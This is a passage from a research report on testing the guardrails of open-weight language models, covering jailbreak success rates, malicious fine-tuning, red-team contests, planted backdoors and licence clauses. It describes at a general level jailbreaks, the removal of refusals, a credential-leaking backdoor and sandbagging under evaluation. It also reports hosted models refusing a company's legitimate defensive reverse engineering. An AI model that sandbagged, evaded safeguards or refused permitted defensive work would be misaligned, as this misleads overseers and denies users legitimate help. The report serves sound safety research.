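The ranking is also based on few conversations. Cisco reports a total of 499 across all models, which would be about 62 for each. A success rate of 40% measured on 62 conversations has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so the order of the models in the middle of the table could be due to chance. Cisco also doesn't report error rates for the study's judge, so nobody can correct the figures for the judge's mistakes.

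Chang and colleagues credit Gemma's low conversation rate to Google's attention to safety. But Gemma was also by far the smallest model, with about one billion parameters, and it may have been worse at following an attacker through a long exchange. They suggest future work comparing different sizes from the same model family, which would help settle the question.

OpenAI's own jailbreak tests provide one outside check on the single-message results. OpenAI measured refusal rates between 96% and 98.2% for gpt-oss-20b, which Cisco's team considers roughly consistent with its own low figure for that model. The team has no equivalent comparison for the conversations, which produced the study's most alarming numbers.

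### What a high score leaves open

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a wrong or useless answer. Human graders for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count a malicious program as harmful even if it would not run, because they were judging whether the model had tried to help. StrongREJECT uses a higher standard, based on whether an answer is specific and convincing, but a convincing recipe can still be wrong. Cisco also counts revealing confidential instructions as a failure, so its failure rates cover much more than help with weapons or crime.

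The same gap exists in Mindgard's jailbreak of Kimi K2.6, described at the start of the report. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian account of the BBC's reporting, notes that Mindgard had not shown whether the model's dangerous answers would work in practice. To find out, testers would need experts to check the answers, or an experiment comparing what people can do with and without the model, because an attack success rate measures only how well the guardrail held.

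Scores also depend heavily on the requests used. Hossain and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with three other safety tests on the altered models. Its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.54 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A model that looks worse than another on one set of requests may therefore look better on a different set.

These test results for Moonshot's models can't be averaged or ranked, because they concern different requests, different conditions and, in one case, a different model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), written for FAR.AI, reported that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of requests when asked directly and on up to 99.4% when testers tried to bypass its safeguards. The security company Gray Swan measured a 64.7% attack success rate on the same model, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models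 Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, but it was testing whether malicious instructions in a prompt could change the system's behaviour. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, assessed the earlier Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits.

Moonshot told the BBC that its model had generally shown a high refusal rate for such requests in internal evaluations. This doesn't contradict Mindgard's jailbreak findings, because Mindgard was trying to get past those refusals. Readers need both results to know how the model responds when someone simply asks and what a determined person might get from it.

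Some testers have a commercial reason to prefer high numbers. Cisco used its own testing product, and it recommends in its study that companies buy further protection. In a disclaimer at the front, it acknowledges that the judge may have made mistakes in both directions and says the findings are meant to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions". Mindgard and Gray Swan also sell AI security. FAR.AI is a non-profit, but one researcher, Kellin Pelrine, contributed to its work on both TamperBench and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the two results are not fully independent.

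An interest in the outcome doesn't make a result false, and other laboratories can check some of these results. Hossain and colleagues have published their testing software, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes with public data, but Cisco's prompts remain private. The *Coin Flip* study excluded hosted models, partly because sending harmful requests had often led to account suspensions.

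## What the findings are used for

Guardrail tests can help a developer decide whether to publish a model and how to train later ones. The results can also serve as a warning to other developers and help companies choose protections for their own products. Tests done before publication have the best chance of preventing harm, because the developer can still keep the weights private.

### Deciding whether to publish the weights

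Before August 2025, developers of open-weight models usually estimated the danger of a release by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI objected that this measures only the published version, which a determined attacker will retrain. They therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking before its release, a process they called malicious fine-tuning.

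The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a model of this size but not build one from scratch. They first trained a copy to stop refusing unsafe requests, after which it refused almost none and kept its general ability. For biology, they trained the model further on specialist material and on using a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

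The team compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a hosted OpenAI model. The team used a version of o3 that did not refuse harmful requests, to estimate the most an attacker could get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking ones. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a danger level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

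| Biology test | What it measures | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that textbooks often omit | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
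| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failed experiments from unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The retrained copy scored higher than human experts on Gryphon Free Response but lower than them at finding errors in procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

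Retraining gpt-oss made little difference to its hacking ability. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and o3 did at least as well on every test. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. A real attacker could keep trying, so the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own machines, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

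OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, without substantially advancing them. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the weights.

OpenAI retrained only its own model, so the comparison with other open models probably overstates the lead of gpt-oss. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss adds little risk. But OpenAI may have underestimated what gpt-oss itself could do, because it used small training sets and simple tools, and did not train the model on the hazardous text it had filtered out.

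Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing each new model with its rivals. If every developer accepts a release that scores up to three points above the best existing open model, ten releases in a row could raise the best score by 30 points without anyone having judged a single release to be a large step. The researchers therefore advise developers to also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

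METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. The review was narrow, since OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and METR did not assess whether the company should publish the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively for its own work and then published the result.

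METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published which test results would lead it to classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close gpt-oss came to those thresholds or what result would have stopped the release. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve its text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

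OpenAI later relied on the same study for gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI had adapted them from gpt-oss without adding biological or cybersecurity data, so it decided that the earlier worst-case estimate still held. Meta took a less demanding approach with its Code World Model. It tested whether the model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of other open models, but did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is hard to defend when free tools let people with little expertise remove a model's refusals.

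*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the approach of Thinking Machines, another American developer, which released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The company says it tests the model and considers whether those who would have to defend against misuse are ready. It favours releasing models in stages and is researching whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. A staged release would give testers time to report a serious flaw while the developer could still act on it.

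No shared standard requires any of this. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that each developer alone decides whether to publish. It also reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with their refusals removed have appeared since the release. OpenAI's study assumed that people would make such copies, so their existence doesn't contradict its conclusion. But because these copies lack refusals, the safety of the release depends on OpenAI having measured the model's abilities correctly.

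### OpenAI's public contest

On the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI opened a contest to find new weaknesses in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the prize fund was $500,000. *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by the German machine-learning centre MCML, reports more than 5,900 participants and over 600 ranked entries. A team including MCML's Shuo Chen finished in the top 20 with a study of guardrails that rely on the model reasoning about safety before it answers. The team found weaknesses that it considered systemic.

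Nils Durner, an independent entrant, received an honourable mention. He writes in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that the jury praised his work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model performs worse when it appears to be under test.

Another team used the weights to study why its jailbreak worked. According to Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, the team trained a classifier on the model's activations and found that the model represented the attacker's text much like its own reasoning about policy. The team could have discovered the jailbreak through a chat service, but it needed the activations to test this explanation. An explanation is more useful to a developer than a single successful input because it may point to a class of failures.

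Fifteen teams presented their work at a closing event where researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke, so at least some findings reached people who could use them. But the contest began after the weights were public, so it could not influence the decision to publish them. The public accounts by MCML and Durner come from people connected with successful entries, and they describe the problems found but no fixes. They show that a prize can attract many people to test a downloadable model, but give little evidence of how much safer OpenAI's later models became as a result.

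### Warning others

Weaknesses found in small open models have sometimes affected hosted models too. Durner reports that one contest finding also applied to OpenAI's o4-mini. A tester who has examined only a model on their own laptop may therefore have information that puts users of a commercial product at risk.

Computer-security researchers usually report flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. A tester of an open-weight model may have to contact the model's developer, companies that have built products on the weights, and providers of hosted models that may share the weakness. The tester can't always identify them all. A private report also achieves little if the developer ignores it. Mindgard had received no reply from Moonshot when CBS News published its account of the Kimi jailbreak.

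Delaying publication gives the provider of a hosted model time to fix it for every user. It helps much less with downloaded copies, because some will still have the weakness however long the tester waits. Testers therefore have to decide which details to publish, as well as when. Wallace and colleagues described their retraining only in general terms and kept the altered weights private. They judged that being open about their method was worth the limited help it might give an attacker.

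Withholding details makes a finding harder to check, as with Cisco's private prompts. A tester can reduce this problem by publishing the model version, the access used, the kinds of requests and the success rate, while giving the working attacks only to developers and trusted researchers. The public then learns how serious the weakness is, and the developers and researchers can verify it.

### How far the comparison with software bugs holds

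Defenders of guardrail testing often compare it to the search for software bugs. In both cases, outsiders find and report flaws, and the maker can release a corrected version. Unrepaired copies also remain in both cases, and old software with known flaws stays in use for years.

The comparison fails when the person running the model benefits from the flaw. The owner of a vulnerable web server may lose money or data, and so has a reason to install the repair, but someone who wants a model's help with a crime has no reason to replace weak guardrails with stronger ones. The comparison works better for a company that offers a downloaded model to its customers, because the company could suffer if the model misbehaves and so has a reason to update it.

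Even a willing company may find an update difficult. A software patch may change a few lines, but strengthening a model's refusals usually requires the developer to train it further and publish new weights. A company that has fine-tuned the old weights has to repeat that work on the new ones and test the result. Casper and colleagues note in their 2026 review that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries. The original developer may not know who maintains these versions, and their users may not know that anyone has reported a flaw.

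A finding does more to protect future models and maintained products than copies already in circulation. Old copies become less attractive as better models appear, but they remain as capable as they were at release. If a model can give serious help with a weapon, a report that its refusals are easy to remove comes too late to contain that model, but it may still lead the developer to train the next one differently.

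### Making guardrails harder to remove

Developers can filter a model's training data to limit what it can reveal even after someone removes its refusals. According to Casper and colleagues, a model's knowledge comes mostly from its initial training and is hard to remove afterwards.

The strongest result for filtering is the experiment described earlier, in which it resisted hostile retraining more than ten times as well as defences added afterwards. Casper's group reports that a filter developed by O'Brien and colleagues in 2025 used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. However, it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering too broadly may make a model less useful to legitimate scientists, while a narrow filter may miss hazardous text.

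OpenAI had less encouraging results from removing hazardous biological text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halving several other sets of biological data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such reduction in its training data. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had made no visible difference.

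This doesn't show that all filtering fails, because the same fact often appears in several documents, so halving a collection may leave most of its facts available. The two models may also have differed in other ways that affected their scores. Casper and colleagues suggest that success depends on how developers filter, and complain that developers rarely say how much they removed. They conclude that removing a whole field of science can have a lasting effect, but that filtering for narrower scientific topics or for simple tendencies such as toxic language does not. Filtering out hacking knowledge is especially difficult, because much of it also helps people defend computers.

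Developers can also train a finished model for tamper resistance. They simulate attempts to restore harmful behaviour and adjust the weights so that those attempts achieve less. A related method, unlearning, tries to suppress dangerous knowledge the model already has. The results so far are poor. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report that researchers have reversed unlearning by retraining models on fewer than 100 examples. Tampering also succeeded against the five hardened Llama models in TamperBench.

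Casper's group argues that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this take more work. How much that helps depends on who is retraining the model. Financial Times journalists removed Llama 3.3's refusals in under ten minutes, so a defence that made the task ten times slower would still delay them by less than two hours. Once one person shares an altered copy, anyone can download it without repeating the work. A defence against skilled attackers must therefore require enough work to stop nearly all of them, but a modest defence may still prevent a company from weakening the safeguards by accident.

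Researchers need a model's weights to measure how well a defence withstands retraining. They retrain the protected model on increasing amounts of harmful material, record how much it takes to restore the harmful behaviour, and check that the model remains useful afterwards. They can't measure this by prompting the model alone, and the provider of a fine-tuning service could block the harmful examples.

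One model's published weights aren't enough to isolate the effect of filtering its training data. Researchers need two models trained the same way, except that only one had filtered data. Developers seldom publish such a pair, and outsiders can't make one without the original training data. Independent groups can train pairs of smaller models, but it is uncertain whether larger models that learn more from each document would need stricter filters.

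Hosted models may benefit from this research too. Bengio and colleagues report that companies with closed models often adopt techniques and protections developed on open ones. General lessons about training may therefore be better evidence that guardrail testing is useful than repairs to the particular model tested.

### Choosing protections for a product

Companies that build on open-weight models can act on test results without waiting for the developer to train another model. They can choose a different model, filter the model's input and output, or restrict which files and tools it can reach. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and Nvidia warn that these companies may have to supply controls that a hosted provider would otherwise run. Both firms have an interest in wider use of open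 models, but here they are telling customers about extra work those models can require.

Cisco's results for gpt-oss-20b show how a company might use a published score. Single hostile messages got past the model's guardrails 6.35% of the time, and hostile conversations did so 39.66% of the time. If the company adds a filter that blocks 90% of the harmful answers, and it works equally well in both cases, about 0.6% of the single messages and 4% of the conversations will still succeed. A company whose product allows long conversations may therefore want a stronger filter or a limit on conversation length.

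This calculation assumes that an attack that gets past the model is no more likely than others to get past the filter. The assumption may be wrong if the attack disguises the meaning of the request, because the disguise could work on both. The company needs to test the whole product, including the filter, before relying on the result.

A published score is also useful only if the company's copy matches the one the testers examined. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its guardrails without making it noticeably worse at its intended tasks. They recommend checking a cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file matches the one its publisher signed. This lets a company know whether it has the same file as the testers, though it can't show that the publisher's version was safe.

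Ordinary testing may not reveal that someone has tampered with a copy of a model. Help Net Security describes research in which the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The altered model worked as a coding assistant and disclosed a project's credentials when triggered. Separately, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. These results support checking where a file came from before testing how it behaves, and keeping credentials out of the model's reach to limit the damage from an undetected backdoor.

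Stricter guardrails can cause problems for defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion, hosted models blocked its work, so it turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2. CBS News reports that the hosted models included Claude Opus and Claude Fable, and that their guardrails treated the company's reverse engineering as an attempted attack. Hugging Face was using the models for security work rather than testing them, but a company preparing for a similar emergency could test in advance whether its chosen model refuses legitimate requests from defenders. An attack success rate would not measure this, because it counts only the harmful requests that a model answers.

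## What model licences allow a tester to do

Developers publish weights under a licence that sets out what users may do with the model. Many of the tests described so far require bypassing or removing the model's guardrails, and some licences forbid this. Others place no limits on use beyond those in the law. During 2026 Google, Meta and NVIDIA each released new open-weight models under licences without a guardrail clause, but many of their older models keep their original terms. A tester therefore has to check the licence for the exact model and version.

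### How a licence works

A licence starts by granting users rights that the law might otherwise reserve to the developer. The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW-1.1 for AI models, and Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted the text to the Open Source Initiative on the foundation's behalf. Its unusually short grant lets anyone "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", and the materials include the weights and any data, documentation and software that come with them. The grant covers copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, because different kinds of law may protect different parts of a release.

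Most grants come with conditions. People who pass on OpenMDW materials must keep the licence text and the copyright and origin notices. Apache 2.0, a common software licence that many AI developers now use, also requires people who pass on modified material to state what they changed.

Some developers add an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that the licence makes binding. For *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers, including 12 that had published the weights of their main models. He found 127 distinct restrictions. Bans on disinformation and on harassment each appeared in 26 policies, while only seven expressly mentioned weapons. Klyman counted a restriction only where the policy named it, so a general ban on crime might still cover weapons. But the policies differ enough that testers can't infer one developer's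 rules from another's.

Licences can also bind people who never dealt with the original developer. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), anyone who shares a Gemma model, or a modified version of one, has to impose Google's use restrictions on the recipient. NVIDIA, for example, made Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3, according to *LLM Info* (2026), its guide to the Nemotron models. A tester who read only the licence NVIDIA chose would miss Google's terms, which users also have to follow.

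A licence may also set out how the user's rights end. Google can terminate its agreement with anyone who breaks a term, and that person must then delete every copy of Gemma and every model derived from it. A tester whose agreement was terminated would have to delete altered copies that other researchers might need to check the findings. OpenMDW-1.1 ends a user's rights only if they bring or join a lawsuit claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright, unless they were responding to a similar lawsuit against them.

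### Why guardrail clauses conflict with open source

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose and "without having to ask for permission", to modify it, "including to change its output", and to study and share it. Removing a model's refusals changes its output, so a licence clause protecting the model's guardrails conflicts with the freedom to modify. A ban on weapons work conflicts with the freedom to use the model for any purpose. Requiring researchers to seek approval would also break the definition, even if the developer approved every request.

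The definition does allow some conditions. For example, a licence may require people who share a modified version to do so under the original terms. That limits how they share the model, but doesn't rule out any purpose.

A licence that permits any purpose gives scammers the same permission as security researchers, but fraud remains a crime regardless of the licence. Developers who restrict how their models are used may do so for their own benefit. Klyman found that some used their policies to keep out competitors or whole industries. A developer could also exclude testers who might embarrass it.

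The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* applies the word "openwashing" to companies that call their systems open source despite such restrictions. A permissive licence alone does not make a model open source either, because the definition also covers code and data. NVIDIA's product page calls its Nemotron models "truly open source", but the company's own guide describes that as inaccurate in the Initiative's sense and notes that the Initiative has not approved OpenMDW-1.1 or NVIDIA's own Nemotron licence. The Initiative was still considering OpenMDW when Open Source For You, a technology magazine, reported on Dolan's submission. A tester needs the right permissions more than the label, and OpenMDW-1.1 gives them whether or not the Initiative approves it.

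### Meta's Llama licences

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has one of the clearest clauses against bypassing guardrails. Item 1(h) forbids any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", and any action that helps someone else do so. It also forbids enabling functions that Meta has disabled. The policy has no exception for research. Item 1(g) separately bans creating malicious code, so a tester who asks the model for malware to see whether it refuses could breach the policy if the model complies.

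Meta did not always include the clause. The same list in its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* ends at item 1(g), the ban on malicious code. Meta released Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between Llama 3 and Llama 4, so testers of those models need to read the policy for the exact version. The version also matters when judging published research. For the TamperBench study, Hossain and colleagues altered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose policy did not forbid removing guardrails.

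Meta used almost the same guardrail clause for its Chameleon model but left out the word "intentionally". TamperBench showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless material can weaken its refusals by accident. A business that did this could answer under the Llama 4 wording that it hadn't intended to, but under the Chameleon wording it would have to argue that accidental damage doesn't count as an action "to circumvent or remove" anything.

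In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites researchers, universities, government agencies and others to email a detailed request for permission if the licence or policy prohibits their intended use or leaves unclear whether it is allowed. Meta considers these requests case by case, but the FAQ gives no criteria or deadline for a decision.

Written permission from Meta could suit a university team planning a long study, since it is safer than relying on an interpretation of the policy. It is less useful to an independent programmer who has just found a weakness and wants to investigate it. Meta also has a conflict of interest, because it decides whether to allow tests that could show its own model to be unsafe. The public can't tell from the policy whom Meta has exempted. Klyman raises a similar concern about companies that negotiate private contracts for uses that a developer's published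 policy forbids.

Other terms can restrict testing even when the guardrail clause does not apply. Meta doesn't grant rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or companies based there. An independent researcher in Berlin therefore has no licence to run the weights for any purpose. She may still use a product that someone else has built on the model, and could test it by sending messages and reading the replies. If she worked for an American company, she could use the weights for that company's work.

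A licence can also limit how a tester uses a model's answers. Meta restricts the use of Llama 2 and Llama 3 outputs to train other AI models. A tester who jailbroke Llama 3 and then trained an automatic judge on its answers might break that term, although the policy does not ban the jailbreak itself. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allows such training with the right attribution.

### How NVIDIA abandoned its guardrail clause

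The April 2025 version of NVIDIA's Open Model License (NVIDIA, 2025) had a stricter clause than Meta's. Anyone who bypassed, disabled or circumvented a safety guardrail in the model, or reduced its "efficacy", automatically lost all rights under the licence. NVIDIA did not have to warn the user first, and the clause did not require intent, so a company that weakened a model's refusals by accident could in principle lose its licence without knowing it.

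Six months later, NVIDIA (2025) added an exception. From October, users lost their rights only if they removed or weakened a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". This helps a business that replaces a model's refusals with its own filter, but is less helpful to a researcher, who may want to see what the model does with no guardrail.

Such a researcher could try to rely on NVIDIA's broad definition of a guardrail, which includes security and authentication mechanisms. Under that definition, an isolated computer with controlled access might count as an appropriate guardrail for an experiment. But restricting who can use the model does not limit what it will do, as refusals do, so it is hard to call the two "substantially similar". The October text is therefore more lenient than the April one but does not clearly allow guardrail removal for research.

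In December, NVIDIA (2025) published a separate licence for its Nemotron models. This licence has no guardrail clause and omits an earlier requirement to follow the company's "Trustworthy AI" terms. It also makes the grant irrevocable, except that users lose their rights if they sue anyone alleging that the model or its outputs infringe a patent or copyright. The NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, has the same terms on these points.

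Both texts still require users to indemnify NVIDIA, which means covering claims that others bring against it because of what those users did with the model. Neither text has a guardrail clause, so publishing a Nemotron model with its refusals removed would not breach one. But if someone harmed by that copy sued NVIDIA, the publisher might have to pay.

OpenMDW-1.1 contains no such indemnity. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would use the licence for future releases in four model families, including Nemotron and Cosmos. By mid-August, according to Dolan, NVIDIA had applied it to 19 models.

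NVIDIA did not relicense everything, however. According to its guide, Nemotron 3 Nano and Super stay under the December licence, while Nano Omni has the April 2026 agreement. Some Nemotron releases still carry the older Open Model License, whose October 2025 text includes the guardrail clause. NVIDIA's open-source website lists that licence, alongside Apache 2.0, for its Isaac GR00T robotics models. NVIDIA's separate Community Model License also still prohibits bypassing a guardrail.

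Finding the right licence text can take work. Nemotron models carry at least six different licence labels, according to NVIDIA's guide. For one of them, Nemotron Parse, the company's own pages name three different licences, and the guide recommends asking NVIDIA which applies. The weights of Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra come without a licence file. Their Hugging Face pages link to terms on other websites, and those terms could change without any trace on the model's page. A careful tester would save a dated copy of the licence when downloading the weights.

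### Google's Gemma terms and other licences

The guardrail clause for Google's older Gemma models covers some jailbreaks more plainly than Meta's does. The *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids attempts "to override or circumvent safety filters" and forbids users to "intentionally drive" the model to act against the policy. A jailbreak that gets the model to write a phishing message seems to fall under the second prohibition, even though it leaves the weights unchanged.

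The policy mentions scientific and educational purposes only as an exception to the ban on sexually explicit content. This weakens any argument that Google implicitly exempted research from the other bans. Google's ban on circumventing safety filters can also affect people who test other companies' products. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a model for filtering unsafe text and images, inherits Google's terms, so the ban may apply to someone who tries to get hostile messages past it.

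Google replaced these terms for Gemma 4, the first models in the family under Apache 2.0. Google explained in *Gemma 4* (2026) that developers would get familiar terms and not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Apache 2.0 has no acceptable use policy or guardrail clause, so an experiment that breaks Google's rules on Gemma 3 can be allowed on Gemma 4.

Meta made a similar change in August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Google said its change was needed to make the terms clear and flexible, and NVIDIA cited a simpler and more consistent standard. Neither gave guardrail testing as a reason. Their new licences allow it, but this may be a side effect of making the models easier for businesses to adopt.

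Some Chinese developers also use permissive licences. Dolan lists ByteDance's Seed-X models and a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) under OpenMDW-1.0. Its only substantive difference from version 1.1 is that a copyright lawsuit does not end the user's rights. Testers may therefore jailbreak these models, remove their guardrails and publish the altered versions.

In a companion post to his study, Klyman reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Baidu banned content that subverted state power or damaged "the honor and interests of the state". The third Chinese developer in his survey, 01.AI, prohibited harming national security in the licence for its open-weight Yi models. Such terms could be a problem for someone testing a model for political bias, who may need to ask it to criticise the Chinese government. DeepSeek's ban was in its product terms of service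 rather than in a licence for particular weights, so it may not have applied to someone running a downloaded copy. Klyman recorded these policies in early 2024, and the terms for newer models may differ.

Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, restrict use in the licence itself. Two international research groups, BigScience and BigCode, used RAILs for their BLOOM and StarCoder 2 models. These licences let people download and modify the models as long as they avoid a list of forbidden uses. Each RAIL can have its own list, so a tester can't tell from the name alone whether guardrail removal is allowed.

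### Four acts under four licences

The table shows whether each licence allows a tester to do four things: try jailbreak prompts on a private copy of the model, fine-tune another private copy until it stops refusing, publish the success rates with a general description of the methods, and publish the altered weights. The answers are based on an ordinary reading of each licence, and a court might disagree. The Gemma 3 column relies on the February 2024 wording of Google's policy.

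| Act | Llama 4 | NVIDIA Open Model License (October 2025) | Gemma 3 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying jailbreak prompts privately | Probably forbidden; depends on whether a prompt can "circumvent" a safety measure | Probably ends the licence; depends on whether a prompt "bypasses" a guardrail | Forbidden if she is trying to get content that the policy bans | Allowed |
| Removing refusals by private fine-tuning | Forbidden | Ends the licence unless she adds a similar guardrail; unclear what would count in a laboratory | Depends on whether trained refusals count as "safety filters" | Allowed |
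| Publishing rates and a general description | No term against it; a working attack could count as helping others circumvent safety measures | No term against it | No term against it; a working attack could count as encouraging others to break the terms | Allowed |
| Publishing the altered weights | Forbidden | Ends the licence unless a similar guardrail comes with them | Depends on whether removing refusals was allowed; Google's terms must go with the weights | Allowed, with the licence and notices |

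Apache 2.0 gives the same answers as OpenMDW-1.1, except that the tester also has to mark the files she changed.

Whether a prompt can violate the Llama 4 clause depends on the meaning of "circumvent". Meta forbids users to "circumvent or remove" safety measures, which suggests that a user can circumvent a measure without removing it. Wording a message to get past a refusal could well count. This reading weakens the argument a tester could make that her prompts are allowed because they leave the model's safety training unchanged.

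She might do better by pointing to the headings. Meta's clause appears in a list of ways to "Violate the law or others' rights", and Google's appears under a ban on "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities". A careful experiment on her own computer may not fit either heading, so she could argue that the clauses cover only circumvention that is also unlawful or malicious. Meta and Google could reply that each heading ends with "including", so everything listed is an example of the forbidden conduct. Both readings are reasonable, so a cautious university lawyer might advise against the test.

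Publishing results is safer under all four licences, because none forbids users to report that a model failed. The risk increases with the amount of detail, since a working jailbreak may help someone bypass a guardrail and a success rate does not. Leaving working attacks out of the published report, as described earlier, is therefore also safer under these licences.

Meta's policy requires licensees to tell the users of their AI systems about any known dangers. A company that finds a serious weakness in a chatbot it built on Llama 4 could therefore break the policy by not disclosing it. But the guardrail clause makes it risky for the company to look for such weaknesses without Meta's permission.

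### The arguments over guardrail clauses

A guardrail clause gives the developer grounds to act before anyone has committed a crime. If someone publishes a copy of Llama 4 with its refusals removed, Meta can claim a breach of the licence and ask for the copy to be removed. Meta would have no such complaint if it had released the model under Apache 2.0, which allows people to make and share such copies. A court might not enforce the clause, but a website that hosts models may act on a credible complaint without waiting for a ruling.

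The clause may also influence users whom nobody monitors. Klyman argues that most companies and users are not bad actors, and that many will follow a clear policy even if the developer rarely enforces it. A business that needs to keep its licence has a reason to leave the refusals in place or, under NVIDIA's October 2025 text, to replace them, which also protects its customers.

Opponents can answer that the clause mainly restricts people who pose little risk. Someone who wants a model's help with fraud is already willing to break the law and is unlikely to worry about a licence, but a university may forbid a study that its lawyers think would breach one.

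Developers also have trouble seeing who breaks the rules. Meta acknowledges that it can't see the inputs or outputs of downloaded Llama models unless users share them. It is unlikely to find out about a criminal who removes a model's refusals and keeps the copy private, but it can read a paper by a researcher who did the same. A clause that forbids private tests can therefore expose honest testers more than abusers, although it also applies to people who openly distribute altered models.

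Limited evidence suggests that such clauses deter testing. Klyman cites research by Longpre and colleagues, which found that none of seven major developers with acceptable use policies gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for protection for this kind of work. Klyman also notes that some developers of research models leave out acceptable use policies, and that adopting one without a research exemption could discourage safety testing. But none of this evidence shows how many tests people abandoned. Many of the developers in Klyman's survey also offered only hosted models, whose users risk losing their accounts as well.

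Google's 2024 wording apparently didn't deter Cisco, which published its tests on Gemma-3-1B-IT under its own name even though they look much like what that wording forbids. A company with its own lawyers can take that risk more easily than a student can. The literature doesn't include studies that people decided not to do, so it can't show how common they are.

Developers also disclose little about enforcement. Klyman reports that in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford University survey, only three of ten leading developers explained how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Without this information, testers can't judge the practical risk of breaking a guardrail clause, and outsiders can't tell whether developers use these clauses mainly against abusers.

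A narrower clause could keep much of the benefit by forbidding people to distribute models with their guardrails removed, or to offer them as a service, while allowing them to alter private copies for testing. The developer could still act against the people it is most able to find, and researchers would not need permission for private experiments. The licence would still fall short of the open-source definition because it would limit sharing. It would also need to let testers give altered copies to reviewers or other laboratories, so that others could check their work on the same weights.

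## Whether licence limits bind, and what protects a researcher in law

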